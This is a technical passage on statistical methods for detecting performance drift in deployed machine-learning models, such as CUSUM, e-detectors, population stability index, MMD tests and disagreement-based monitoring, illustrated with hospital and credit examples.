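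CUSUM suits gradual decline because it is good at detecting small changes, but it can still miss very small ones. With the weights above, the sum tends to rise only once sensitivity drops below about 85.5%. If sensitivity fell by one percentage point a week, more than four weeks would pass before the sum tended to rise. Designers can make the chart respond to smaller declines by tuning it to a smaller drop, but it will then take longer to detect larger ones.

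### Lorden's bound

In 1971 Lorden showed how short the delay can be. He considered all procedures whose mean gap between false alarms is at least γ cases, and measured each by its mean delay in the worst case, meaning the least favourable moment for the change and the least favourable data before it. As γ grows, the smallest achievable delay approaches

delay ≈ log γ / I

where I is the information each case carries about the change. It equals the average weight per case after the change, 0.044 in the example. Mathematicians call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions.

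The logarithm arises because each case multiplies the odds that the sensitivity has fallen, by 2 for a miss and by 8/9 for a hit. Suppose the hospital starts a new test at every bleed and stops it when the product of these factors reaches γ. If the sensitivity hasn't changed, each test has at most a 1/γ chance of ever reaching γ. Lorden proved that the first alarm from any of these tests then takes at least γ cases on average. CUSUM is equivalent to running all of them, because its sum always corresponds to the test with the strongest evidence. After a change, the logarithm of the product in the test that began at that moment grows by I per case, so the test needs about log γ / I cases to finish. George Moustakides strengthened the result in 1986 by proving that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure for every γ, provided that its threshold makes the average time to a false alarm exactly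 γ cases. Both results assume independent cases and known distributions before and after the change.

With thresholds of log γ, the hospital's delays come out as follows.

| Fall in sensitivity | Information per case | One false alarm per 1,000 bleeds | One false alarm per 10,000 bleeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 0.044 | 156 bleeds (8 weeks) | 207 bleeds (10 weeks) |
| 90% to 50% | 0.511 | 14 bleeds (under a week) | 18 bleeds (under a week) |

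A tenfold cut in false alarms lengthens the delay by only a third. During the delay, the detector misses one more bleed in every ten than it should, so the stricter setting leads to about five extra missed bleeds for each such deviation. The delay depends far more on the size of the change. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 85%, each bleed provides only 0.012 units of information, and at one false alarm per 1,000 bleeds the delay grows to about 560 bleeds, or more than six months.

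These figures are approximate and tend to overstate the delay. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) sets out the proof that a threshold of b gives a run length above eᵇ, and a sharper formula that multiplies eᵇ by a constant. That constant is large in the bleed example, so a threshold of log 1,000 gives more than 30,000 bleeds between false alarms. A chart tuned to give exactly 1,000 would need about 62 bleeds to detect the fall to 80%, and one tuned to give 10,000 would need about 111. Lorden's formula describes the limit of very rare false alarms, so shorter delays at these settings don't contradict it. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 50 bleeds to the delay on either calculation.

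Halme and Koivunen checked the relationship by simulation. They shifted the mean of random noise by half a standard deviation and plotted CUSUM's worst-case delay against the logarithm of the run length. The points fell on a straight line with a slope of 1/I, as the theory predicts.

Averaging the detection delay gives every lost week equal weight, which may be wrong when losses compound. Halme and Koivunen describe Vincent Poor's version of CUSUM for losses that grow exponentially with the delay. It adds a fixed positive amount to the sum at every case, so that the sum reaches the threshold sooner. They suggest healthcare and finance as possible uses. In both fields, detection is also delayed because a chart of hits and misses cannot be updated until the outcome labels arrive.

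### Guarantees for every look

A long average gap between false alarms does not rule out early ones. A monitor that is equally likely to raise its first false alarm at case 1 or case 1,999 has an average run length of 1,000, yet about half the hospitals that install it would get a false alarm on the first case. Sensible charts are less extreme, but if false alarms arrive at random with a mean gap of 1,000 bleeds, a hospital that confirms 1,040 bleeds a year has about a 65% chance of a false alarm in its first year.

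Repeated significance tests have a similar problem. A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single run of a test. If the hospital runs the test on new data each week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%.

One remedy starts from the e-value, a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 when nothing has changed. It is like the payout from a fair €1 bet against "no change". Since the average payout is at most €1, a payout of €20 or more can occur at most 5% of the time. The likelihood ratios used in CUSUM already form such a bet. A miss multiplies the stake by 2 and a hit by 8/9, so at a miss rate of 10% the average factor is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. A bettor who carries the winnings from case to case produces an e-process. If nothing has changed, the winnings have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching €20, so an alarm set at that level keeps the same limit on false alarms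 however long the monitor runs and whenever somebody checks it.

This lifetime guarantee can greatly delay detection. If the fall to 80% comes at the start, the stake reaches €20 after about 67 bleeds. If it comes after ten quiet weeks, the stake has typically shrunk to less than a tenth of a cent, and recovering that loss brings the delay to about 230 bleeds. The delay grows with each further quiet week before the fall.

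Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, analyses a compromise called an e-detector, whose permitted average grows by 1 with each case instead of staying at 1. With an alarm threshold of b, the average run length is at least b, and for every t

P(false alarm by case t) ≤ t/b

This rules out the coin-tossing monitor, whose chance of alarming at the first case is one half, when the limit is one in a thousand. CUSUM is an e-detector once its sum is converted from logarithms back to odds. To keep the chance of a false alarm in the first year to at most 5%, the hospital would set b at 1,040/0.05 = 20,800. By the same first-order calculation as before, the delay for a fall to 80% is then about 224 bleeds instead of 156. Some extra delay is unavoidable. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) proves that when designers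 cap the chance of any false alarm over a whole period, the minimum delay grows with the logarithm of the period's length.

### Fifty monitors

Hospitals and banks usually need to track more than one number. Tracking ten measures for each of five patient groups takes 50 monitors. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm in any week, staff can expect 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false alarms a week, or 130 a year. If the monitors were independent, about one week in thirteen would have no false alarms. Real monitors share patients and data feeds, so their false alarms tend to come in bursts, but the average is still 2.5 a week.

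The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the error rate by the number of monitors. Each monitor then has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per week, and the whole set produces about one false alarm every 20 weeks. For a CUSUM, making false alarms 50 times rarer adds log 50 / 0.044, or about 88 bleeds, to the delay. That is more than four weeks, or about 22 weeks for a patient group with only a fifth of the bleeds.

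Controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, is less demanding, because each monitor needs less evidence when many show it at once. With e-BH, the version for e-values, a 5% false discovery rate across 50 monitors requires an e-value of 50/0.05 = 1,000 if only one monitor shows evidence. If ten do, each needs only 100, which shortens the detection delay by about 52 bleeds in the example. This helps after a data-feed fault, which tends to disturb many measures at once, but not when a decline affects a single patient group.

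Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that when monitoring has no end date, any system with a finite average run length has a worst-case false discovery rate of 100%. Such a system eventually raises an alarm even if nothing ever changes. If staff wait for that first alarm and then write their report, every change they report is false, however long they waited.

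Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose limiting the ratio of error to expected monitoring time, which they call "error over patience". At a limit of 0.001 a week, the false discovery rate is at most 5% if staff expect to monitor for 50 weeks before reporting. The method runs one e-detector on each data stream and combines them using e-BH, without requiring the streams to be independent. In simulations with fixed change dates, it found more true changes than a time-adjusted CUSUM and reported them sooner. Methods that pool all streams can raise an alarm even earlier, but they don't identify which stream has changed.

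Another rule they discuss controls the false discovery rate at every fixed date by dividing each stream's evidence by the time elapsed. Detecting a change in week 100 then takes ten times as much evidence as detecting one in week 10. In the bleed example, that means another 52 cases, so the monitor detects changes more slowly as the model ages, when monitoring may be more necessary.

### Monitoring as hypothesis testing

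Few organisations state any of these error rates. Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals check their models sporadically and by hand, and that every monitoring decision should instead be a hypothesis test. They propose first testing whether the data have changed since the reference period. If they have, the next step is to test whether performance has dropped by more than the tolerable amount τ, or below a fixed minimum. The last step is to look for the patients most affected. The designers must state in advance how often the test will raise a false alarm and how often it will miss a real drop, so regulators can check the procedure and other hospitals can repeat it.

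Stating both rates helps because a low false-alarm rate can hide a weak test. The five-miss limit for a week of 20 bleeds has a false-alarm rate of only 4.3%, but it misses the fall to 80% in 63% of weeks. A single week without an alarm is therefore only weak evidence that the detector is sound.

The stated rates hold only if cases within each period are independent and come from the same distribution, as Dolin and colleagues assume. Hospital cases often don't meet these conditions. Suppose the misses in any one week have a correlation of just 0.05 because the scans share a scanner and a technician. With 20 bleeds, the true standard deviation is then 40% larger than the binomial formula gives, so limits intended to be at three standard deviations are at about 2.1. Under a normal approximation, false alarms become roughly 12 times as frequent.

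Large counts make the problem worse. *The I′-chart*, which proposes a modified Shewhart chart for healthcare, notes that the binomial assumption frequently fails for higher counts. If the card company that flags 0.50% of its payments handles a million payments a week, the binomial formula gives a standard deviation of 0.007 percentage points, but the observed week-to-week standard deviation is 0.02 points. Limits based on the formula would raise a false alarm in nearly three weeks out of ten. The company can avoid this by estimating the spread from past weeks, as it did when it set its reference limits.

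Dolin and colleagues raise a similar objection to conformal monitoring, a rival approach that ranks each new case against past ones. Its central assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information, and they call this fragile in healthcare. Their own tests assume at least as much within each period, because they require independent cases from one distribution, which are always exchangeable. They acknowledge this limitation and leave dependence over time to future work.

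The reference must also be accurate and stable. After ten weeks the hospital has only 200 bleeds from which to estimate sensitivity, so an estimate of 90% could easily be two points too high. If the true figure is 88%, a CUSUM tuned for one false alarm per 1,000 bleeds would raise one about every 400 bleeds. The reference can also change with the seasons. Feng and colleagues suggest predicting each observation from known sources of variation, such as the time of year, and monitoring only what the prediction leaves unexplained. This works for winter flu but not for a change nobody has seen before.

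The delay also depends strongly on the choice of τ, the drop to be tolerated. With a known reference sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a test that counts any drop as a deviation needs about 70 bleeds, or three and a half weeks, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 80%. If the hospital tolerates a drop of five points, the test has to distinguish 80% from 85%, which takes about 340 bleeds, or 17 weeks. Sequential methods slow down too, because the information per case falls in the same proportion, from 0.044 to 0.009. Dolin and colleagues say that τ should reflect a clinically meaningful loss, but radiologists, managers and the vendor may disagree about what that is, and statistics cannot settle the disagreement.

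These objections weaken the claim that hypothesis tests have exact error rates more than they weaken the case for using the tests. An informal check depends on the same assumptions, only implicitly. A hospital can test a monitor's stated false-alarm rate by running the monitor on data from a past period it trusts and counting the alarms.

### A sequential method with measured delays

Conformal monitoring has also advanced beyond the version that Dolin and colleagues criticised. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, combine it with betting. For each labelled case, their method measures how wrong the watched model was and ranks that error among errors on earlier cases. The share of earlier errors that are larger, with ties broken at random, gives a p-value. When nothing has changed, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The method bets that they won't, multiplying its stake each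 time by

1 + ε(p − 0.5)

where ε is −1, 0 or 1. With ε at −1, a surprisingly large error with p = 0.02 multiplies the stake by 1.48, while an ordinary one with p = 0.90 multiplies it by 0.60. An alarm at 100 times the original stake has at most a 1% chance of ever being false.

Such a monitor would also alarm at harmless covariate shift. WATCH therefore runs a second betting process on the inputs alone. When that process detects a new mix of cases, the main one gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the current ones. It then alarms only if the errors have changed by more than the new mix explains. If the main process alarms and the input process does not, concept drift is the likely cause. This answers the objection by Dolin and colleagues that conformal methods cannot distinguish covariate shift from concept drift.

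Prinster and colleagues introduced concept drift into three datasets and averaged the detection delay over 200 runs. They compared WATCH with an earlier method that tracks the model's prediction errors directly.

| Dataset | WATCH, 1% lifetime false-alarm rate | Earlier method, same rate | WATCH, run length 20,000 | Earlier method, same run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 cases | 537 | 102 | 111 |
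| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

With a lifetime guarantee, WATCH was three to five times as fast. With a guarantee on the average run length, its advantage was much smaller, and it disappeared on the bicycle data. WATCH needed between 14 and 34 more cases to detect the change with the lifetime guarantee than with the run-length guarantee.

In a separate test on the medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of people after the first 500 of 3,000 cases without making the model's prediction ranges less reliable. The unweighted betting method raised unnecessary alarms, but WATCH did not.

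All these delays are counted in labelled cases, and the experiments supplied each label immediately. At 20 labelled cases a week, the lifetime-guarantee delays would last about six to ten weeks. The guarantee also assumes that each new case may depend on which cases came before it, but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues added this assumption after finding an error in one of their theorems. They report that the correction does not affect the experiments. In a hospital during an outbreak, however, each patient tends to resemble the last few, so order matters and the true false-alarm rate could exceed 1%.

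## Detecting change before outcomes are known

Until outcome labels arrive, a monitor can use only the model's inputs and outputs and anything computed from them. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 papers, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) note that engineers use drift in these data as a proxy for accuracy when labels are missing.

### Checks on the data feed

The simplest monitor checks whether the data arrived intact. For each field, an engineer specifies the expected format, the allowed range and the usual share of missing values, and software checks every record or batch against these rules. If payment amounts arrive in cents instead of euros, the median payment rises a hundredfold, and a limit on the daily median catches the fault on the first day. Suppose a laboratory value is normally missing for 2% of patients. In a batch of 1,000, a share of 6% would be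 nine standard deviations above that.

Rules for single records miss faults that produce plausible values, such as the D-dimer feed that halved every result. A limit on the field's weekly median would catch that fault. The checks also need to run on the raw data. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) filled gaps in patients' laboratory results by copying earlier or later values, a standard step that can make a dead feed look like a run of steady results. Feed checks don't test whether the model handles correct data well.

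### The population stability index

Even when every record is valid, the mix of cases can change. Banks usually check the mix with the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts cases into groups, such as bands of a credit score, and computes

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of group i in the reference period and qᵢ its share now. Suppose a lender's applicants used to be 50% low risk, 30% medium and 20% high, and are now 40%, 30% and 30%:

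- low risk: (0.40 − 0.50) × ln(0.40/0.50) = 0.022
- medium risk: (0.30 − 0.30) × ln(0.30/0.30) = 0
- high risk: (0.30 − 0.20) × ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.041

The total is 0.063, below the usual warning threshold of 0.10, so the lender would normally take no action. But if the three bands default at rates of 2%, 5% and 12%, the lender's expected default rate has risen from 4.9% to 5.9%.

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the population stability index and its thresholds to a 1994 work by Lewis, who coined the name. In Lewis's example, a value below 0.10 needs no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may mean rebuilding the model. Lewis did not derive these thresholds from a statistical test. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) observes that people apply them without considering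 how often they raise false alarms or miss changes.

Both rates depend on sample size. If nothing has changed and the reference shares are known exactly, n × PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of current cases and B the number of groups. For three groups, the probability that chance alone produces a PSI of x or more is then about e^(−nx/2). Chance would produce a PSI of at least 0.063 about 21% of the time with 50 applicants and practically never with 1,000, yet the rule classifies that value the same way in both cases.

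When the data have not changed, the average PSI is about (B − 1)/n, where B is the number of groups and n is the number of cases. Small samples therefore inflate PSI, and using more groups inflates it further. With ten groups and 50 cases, the average is 0.18, well above the warning threshold. This may explain much of Singh's result, in which daily batches of 50 unchanged records set off a PSI alarm every day.

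Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million datasets for each of several sample sizes and counted how often the population stability index (PSI) reached 0.25, the threshold for rebuilding a model. The change they call moderate has a true PSI of 0.10.

| Cases | No change, 5 groups | No change, 10 groups | Moderate change, 5 groups | Moderate change, 10 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.3% | 23.6% | 25.4% | 54.6% |
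| 100 | 0.01% | 0.9% | 8.7% | 25.1% |
| 500 | 0% | 0% | 0.01% | 0.03% |

They think the first row shows too many calls to rebuild and the last row too few. The first criticism is sound, but the second is weaker. A change with a true PSI of 0.10 should fall below 0.25 when measured accurately, and with 500 cases it would still exceed the threshold for investigation more often than not. Chance also affects results near the upper threshold. In *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022), one altered variable had an average PSI above 0.25, but 27.5% of the simulated datasets gave a value below it.

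As a replacement, Potgieter and colleagues propose a chi-square statistic with a stated tolerance, the largest change in any group's share that the bank will accept. A tolerance is a better basis for a decision than 0.10 or 0.25. However, they recommend setting it as a multiple of the sampling error, which shrinks as data accumulate. For 50 cases in five equal groups the tolerance is 4 percentage points per group, and for 10,000 cases in 20 groups it is 0.15 points. A large bank that followed the recommendation would investigate changes too small to affect its losses. It would do better to base the tolerance on how much a change in the mix would cost, as in the lender's example.

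A simpler fix is to add error bars to the PSI. Burakov and Sudjianto (2026), in *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk*, calculated a weekly PSI for the number of credit inquiries on loan applications. It spiked in April 2020, but lockdown had cut their sample to as few as 82 applications in a week, and the 95% confidence band was very wide. From May the PSI stayed moderately high and the band excluded zero, which they interpret as real drift. But their formula makes the bands too narrow because it treats the differences between shares as exact and only the logarithms as uncertain. For a PSI of 0.063 from 82 applications, it gives a band from about 0.01 to 0.12. Allowing for both sources of error roughly doubles the width, and the band then includes zero. The drift from May is still credible because it lasted for many weeks.

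*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns of a different problem with rare groups, which can move the index much more than common groups do for the same change in share. A group that grows from 0.1% of applicants to 5% adds 0.19 to the index, whereas one that grows from 20% to 24.9% adds only 0.01.

PSI also examines one variable at a time, so it can miss changes in how variables combine. Suppose half of a card company's payments are online, half are made at night, and a quarter are both. If all online payments move to the night and all shop payments to the day, online and night payments each remain at 50% of the total, and the PSI for both variables is zero. But half of all payments are now both online and at night, and the fraud model may never have learned how risky that combination is at such a volume.

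### Comparing whole samples

A two-sample test compares complete cases, so it can detect a change in how variables combine. It takes a sample from the reference period and a recent one, and asks how often a single unchanged distribution would produce two samples this different. A common measure of the difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a similarity score for any two cases, close to 1 if they are nearly identical and close to 0 if they have little in common. Then

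MMD² = (average similarity within the reference sample) + (average similarity within the recent sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

If both samples come from the same distribution, cases resemble the other sample as much as their own, and the value is near zero. To decide how large a value is too large, the monitor pools the two samples, splits the cases at random into two new groups and recalculates the value. If nine of 999 such shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, the p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.01.

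Subasri and colleagues applied this test to records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The model they monitored predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They tried several combinations of test and data on artificial shifts, and MMD worked best when they compared the model's output probabilities instead of its 91 inputs. The monitor registered no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, a blood test for heart damage. At another hospital, doctors began to order fewer tests for D-dimer and for BNP, a marker of heart failure, and the monitor detected both changes. These changes were worth detecting because the model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12.

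Comparing the whole COVID-19 pandemic period with earlier data showed no shift, but a rolling 14-day window revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave. A short window keeps a brief disturbance from being diluted, but it contains fewer cases, which makes small changes harder to detect.

A change in the mix of patients matters most when the model works better for some groups than for others. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, a model for diabetic eye disease had a sensitivity of 50% in one ethnic group and 79% in another. If a clinic's patients with the disease all came from the second group at first and later came equally from both, overall sensitivity would drop by more than 14 points without any change in the model. A two-sample test could detect the new mix but could not measure the drop in sensitivity.

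### Distances between images

Comparing X-rays pixel by pixel is of little use, because two normal chests can differ in thousands of pixels. Monitors therefore use embeddings. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, its embedding, in such a way that images with similar content get similar lists. The monitor then measures how far a new embedding lies from the reference ones. The Mahalanobis distance does this while allowing for the way the numbers normally vary together:

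D = √((x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the new embedding, μ is the average reference embedding, and S is the covariance matrix, which records the spread of each number in the embedding and its correlation with the others. For example, if two numbers each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, an image one unit above average on both has a distance of 1.0, because the two usually rise together. An image one unit above average on the first and one unit below on the second has a distance of 4.5, although neither number is unusual on its own.

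In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024), a study led by the US Food and Drug Administration, Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues combined such distances with control charts. Limits of three standard deviations caught 98% of images that were not chest X-rays, and 85% of children's X-rays in a stream meant for adults. In simulated streams, a CUSUM chart of daily averages detected children's images within a day of their arrival and CT scans in the wrong plane within a few days. A radiographer would also notice errors this large. A new scanner or a slow change in positioning would move the embeddings less.

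A monitor of a model's embeddings can also raise alarms over changes that cannot affect the model's outputs. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as by blurring them or changing the contrast, and ran them through two public classifiers. A monitor of the classifiers' internal embeddings raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and a monitor of five outputs did so in 52%. The researchers then made six harmless changes to the embeddings that left every output the same. This was possible because each classifier's last layer computes 18 outputs as weighted sums of the embedding's 1,024 numbers, so many changes to the embedding cancel out in every sum. The embedding monitor raised an alarm for all six changes, and the output monitor raised none.

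The opposite failure occurred with two other networks. Badea and colleagues shifted each network's outputs directly by three different amounts, for six shifts in all. The output monitor detected the four larger shifts, while the embedding monitor missed all six. Outputs can therefore change without triggering an embedding alarm.

No signal predicted harm best on every measure. The average movement in output probabilities best predicted a worse Brier score, the mean squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes. An embedding signal best predicted loss of AUC, while the average movement in probabilities did worse than guessing the average loss each time. Both main classifiers were weak, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71 against the study's minimum of 0.75, and the alterations were artificial. Neither limitation affects the constructed changes, which follow from the arithmetic of the last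 layer.

### Output rates and confidence

The simplest output signal is the share of cases that the model flags:

flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

A sudden change in the share of cases a model flags is a good sign of a new model version or a badly set threshold. The London mammography team adjusted its model because of a high recall rate. The flagged share is a poor sign of lost sensitivity, because a fall in prevalence, the share of cases that have the condition, can have the same effect. At Geneva, the bleed detector flagged 17.6% of scans. That share would drop to 16.1% if the detector's sensitivity fell from 84% to 74%, or if the detector stayed the same and the prevalence of bleeds fell from 15.4% to 13.4%.

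A model's reported probabilities can be used to estimate its accuracy directly, without waiting for labels. Suppose the model chooses between two answers, and its confidence is the probability it gives to the chosen one. If the probabilities are calibrated, the average confidence equals the expected accuracy. With 600 cases at 95% confidence and 400 at 70%, the expected number of correct answers is 570 + 280 = 850, or 85%. If 300 of next month's 1,000 cases are at 95% and 700 are at 70%, the estimate falls to 77.5%.

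Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence works when the data contain more of the cases that were already difficult for the model. It fails when calibration breaks down, as it does under many shifts. In the flu example, patients with a score of 0.30 had a 30% probability of flu in October and 73% in January. The model predicts "no flu" for these patients with 70% confidence, so its estimated accuracy is 70% in both months, but its true accuracy in January is 27%. Zamzmi and colleagues point out that neural networks can also give very confident predictions for images unlike any in their training data.

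Another approach is to train a second model to predict the first model's errors from that model's outputs. In chest X-ray tests by Badea and colleagues, two such error models explained only 6% and 8% of the variation in error between images, and the researchers described them as too weak for a fair test of the approach. The result still shows that a hospital would have to validate its own error model before relying on it.

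### Three signals at two NHS trusts

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system that combines three label-free signals. The researchers used it to monitor two commercial chest X-ray products at two NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals in the UK's National Health Service. The system is federated, meaning that each trust processes its images locally and shares only summary figures. Results appeared on the dashboard an average of 20 seconds after an image arrived. The study was a simulation on past images, 898 at one trust and 564 at the other, and the products' outputs were not used in patient care. Several of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company that makes the platform.

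For the inputs, the researchers computed embeddings with a Microsoft network and condensed them to 27 numbers that kept 88% of the variation. They calculated Hotelling's T², the square of the Mahalanobis distance, for each image. To set the threshold, they drew 1,000 random resamples of the images, found the 90th percentile of T² in each, and took a value near the top of those 1,000 results. At the first trust, 78 of the 898 images exceeded it. Luis and colleagues attribute about 90% of these to problems of image quality, mostly poor positioning, along with implants and artefacts. However, a threshold just above the 90th percentile of the same images will flag nearly a tenth of them whatever their quality, so the number flagged is not evidence of drift. The study doesn't report how many unflagged images had similar faults, so we can't tell how many the method missed.

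To monitor the outputs, the researchers predicted from each patient's age and sex how likely the product was to report a given finding, then ran CUSUM charts on the difference between prediction and output. They used one set of charts to detect a doubling of the odds of a positive finding and another to detect a halving. With this adjustment, a positive finding adds more to the doubling chart's sum when it is less expected. If a patient's expected probability is 10%, doubling the odds raises it to 18%, and a positive finding adds 0.60. If the expected probability is 40%, a positive finding adds only 0.36.

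No simple formula gives the right threshold when every patient has a different probability. The researchers therefore simulated 5,000 runs of stable performance for each finding and chose limits that produced a false alarm in about 5% of them. Most charts stayed within their limits. One product began to report diffuse upper airspace opacity more often than expected, and aortic arch calcification and unfolded aorta less often. The other reported more mediastinal masses, which are growths between the lungs, than expected.

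These four signals could all be chance. The 5% false-alarm rate applies to each chart separately, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not correct for running many charts. If the two products had 40 findings between them, there would be 80 charts and an average of four false alarms. Age and sex also leave out much of what makes patients differ, such as whether they come from a ward or a clinic.

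The third signal was agreement between readers and the AI. Four readers at each trust reviewed 180 X-rays over ten sessions in three months, and accepted an output only if they agreed with every finding in it. At the first trust, agreement began at 72% and showed no trend. At the second, the odds of acceptance grew by about 8% per session, raising the fitted rate from 70% to roughly 83%. No individual reader crossed the control limits. The increase might reflect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny, or the readers might have learned when the product was reliable. Without labels, there is no way to tell which explanation is right. The first trust's readers were experienced radiographers with time set aside for the reviews, while the second's were junior doctors who fitted them around on-call work.

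Input and output results exist for the first trust only, because the platform deleted raw data after 30 days and the team extracted the second trust's data too late. A hospital that investigates an alarm months afterwards would have the same problem. More importantly, neither vendor updated its product during the study and the researchers introduced no faults, so there was no known deviation with which to measure a detection rate or delay. The study does show that a hospital can run these three monitors together.

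### Disagreement between models

Many different models can fit the same reference data equally well. They give nearly the same answers on familiar cases but can diverge on unfamiliar ones, where the data does not determine the answer. Widespread disagreement among them on new cases is therefore a sign that the monitored model's answers have little basis in the data. Fang and colleagues applied a similar idea to individual head scans with their five networks.

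*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) turns it into a three-step test for batches of cases, called Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M).

1. **Train.** The developers give the watched model a last layer that holds a range of plausible weights instead of one fixed set. The model's own answer is the average over that range.
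2. **Calibrate.** The monitor takes a batch of reference cases that played no part in training and draws many alternative sets of answers from the range. It counts how often each set differs from the model's own answers and keeps the highest rate. Repeating this for many batches shows how high the maximum usually gets.
3. **Deploy.** The monitor does the same for each batch of new cases. It alarms if the highest disagreement rate exceeds a chosen percentile of the calibration results, such as the 90th for a false-alarm rate of 10%.

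Suppose a batch has 50 patients, and in 90% of calibration rounds the highest disagreement is on fewer than 10 of them. Disagreement on 14 patients in a new batch would set off an alarm. After calibration, the monitor needs neither labels nor the training data, which helps where privacy rules restrict access to patient records.

Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealised version with two possible answers, which searches all models that fit the reference data well. If disagreement has not increased for any of these models, the false-alarm rate is at most

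α + (1 − α) × O(e^(−nε₀² + d))

where α is the chosen rate, n the number of training cases, d a measure of the model family's complexity and ε₀ a safety margin on the error rate. The second term becomes negligible as n grows. When disagreement does increase, the number of new cases needed for reliable detection grows in proportion to 1/(ξ − 2ε)². Here ξ is the largest increase that any of the models shows and ε is the watched model's original error rate. For a model with 10% errors, disagreement would have to rise by more than 20 percentage points before this bound applied at all.

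The guarantees assume that cases within a batch are independent and that the rule linking inputs to outcomes stays the same. The idealised test also has almost no power against one kind of shift, however many cases it gets. This can happen when the highest disagreement is already large in the reference period, so a new disagreement elsewhere does not exceed it. It is less likely when the monitored model is more accurate.

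Rising disagreement is weaker evidence of falling accuracy than the paper suggests. If the true rule is unchanged and accuracy falls, at least one well-fitting model, the rule itself, must disagree with the watched model more than before. Ruling out false alarms requires the converse, that a rise in disagreement means accuracy has fallen. The proof of the converse requires disagreement to rise by at least twice the total variation distance between old and new inputs, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of cases. The cases on which two models disagree form one such set, so disagreement cannot rise by more than this distance, and the condition cannot be met. A shift that makes the alternative models disagree while the watched model remains accurate can therefore still cause an alarm, and how often this happens has to be measured by experiment.

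Nguyen and colleagues set the false-alarm rate at 10% and measured how often each method detected a shift known to reduce accuracy. The table compares D3M with Detectron, an earlier disagreement method that needs the training data during monitoring, and with a test that trains a classifier to tell old cases from new.

| Data | New cases | D3M | Detectron | Old-versus-new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
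| Heart disease records | 10 | 38% | 24% | 15% |
| Heart disease records | 20 | 25% | 57% | 51% |
| Heart disease records | 50 | 69% | 82% | 98% |
| Lymph node slides | 10 | 89% | 97% | 11% |
| Lymph node slides | 20 | 93% | 100% | 59% |
| Lymph node slides | 50 | 99% | 96% | 59% |

D3M performed well on the slides but inconsistently on the heart records, where its detection rate had a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points across repeated runs of 20 or 50 cases. A hospital sets up its monitor once, so it could easily get one of the poor runs.

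Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M for false alarms on records from general medical wards. They trained a model on data from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then applied it to each later half-year. The model's performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms at a 5% setting, while the comparison methods raised more. In another test, they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the new cases. Accuracy fell sharply, and every method, including D3M, detected the drop. The evidence for D3M is therefore mainly that it raises few false alarms when performance changes little over time.

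### Why inputs alone cannot reveal pure concept drift

D3M works only if the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same, so it offers no protection when that relationship changes. No refinement of the method can remove this limit.

1. The monitor's decision depends only on the inputs. Outputs, embeddings, confidence and disagreement all count as inputs here, because software computes them from the inputs and a fixed model.
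2. In pure concept drift, the distribution of the input stream stays the same and only P(Y|X) changes.
3. The monitor therefore receives data from the same distribution whether or not the drift has occurred.
4. A fixed procedure applied to data from the same distribution raises alarms at the same rate.

The probability of an alarm after the drift thus equals the false-alarm rate. A monitor with a 5% chance of a false alarm each week still has a 5% weekly chance of an alarm after the drift, and more data or a better network will not raise that chance. The lowered blood-sugar limit for diabetes is a clear example, since the same patients arrive with the same readings but some now have a different diagnosis. Solozobov deliberately altered loan outcomes to produce the same effect.

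Some researchers nonetheless report detecting concept drift without labels. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025), a paper from American Express, uses control charts, and *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) proposes tracking changes in P(Y|X) indirectly. Such methods can work when the inputs change along with the risk. For example, when thieves switch to small grocery payments, the number of such payments rises. Most real drift probably leaves some trace of this kind, but the trace may be faint, and its size need not match the harm.

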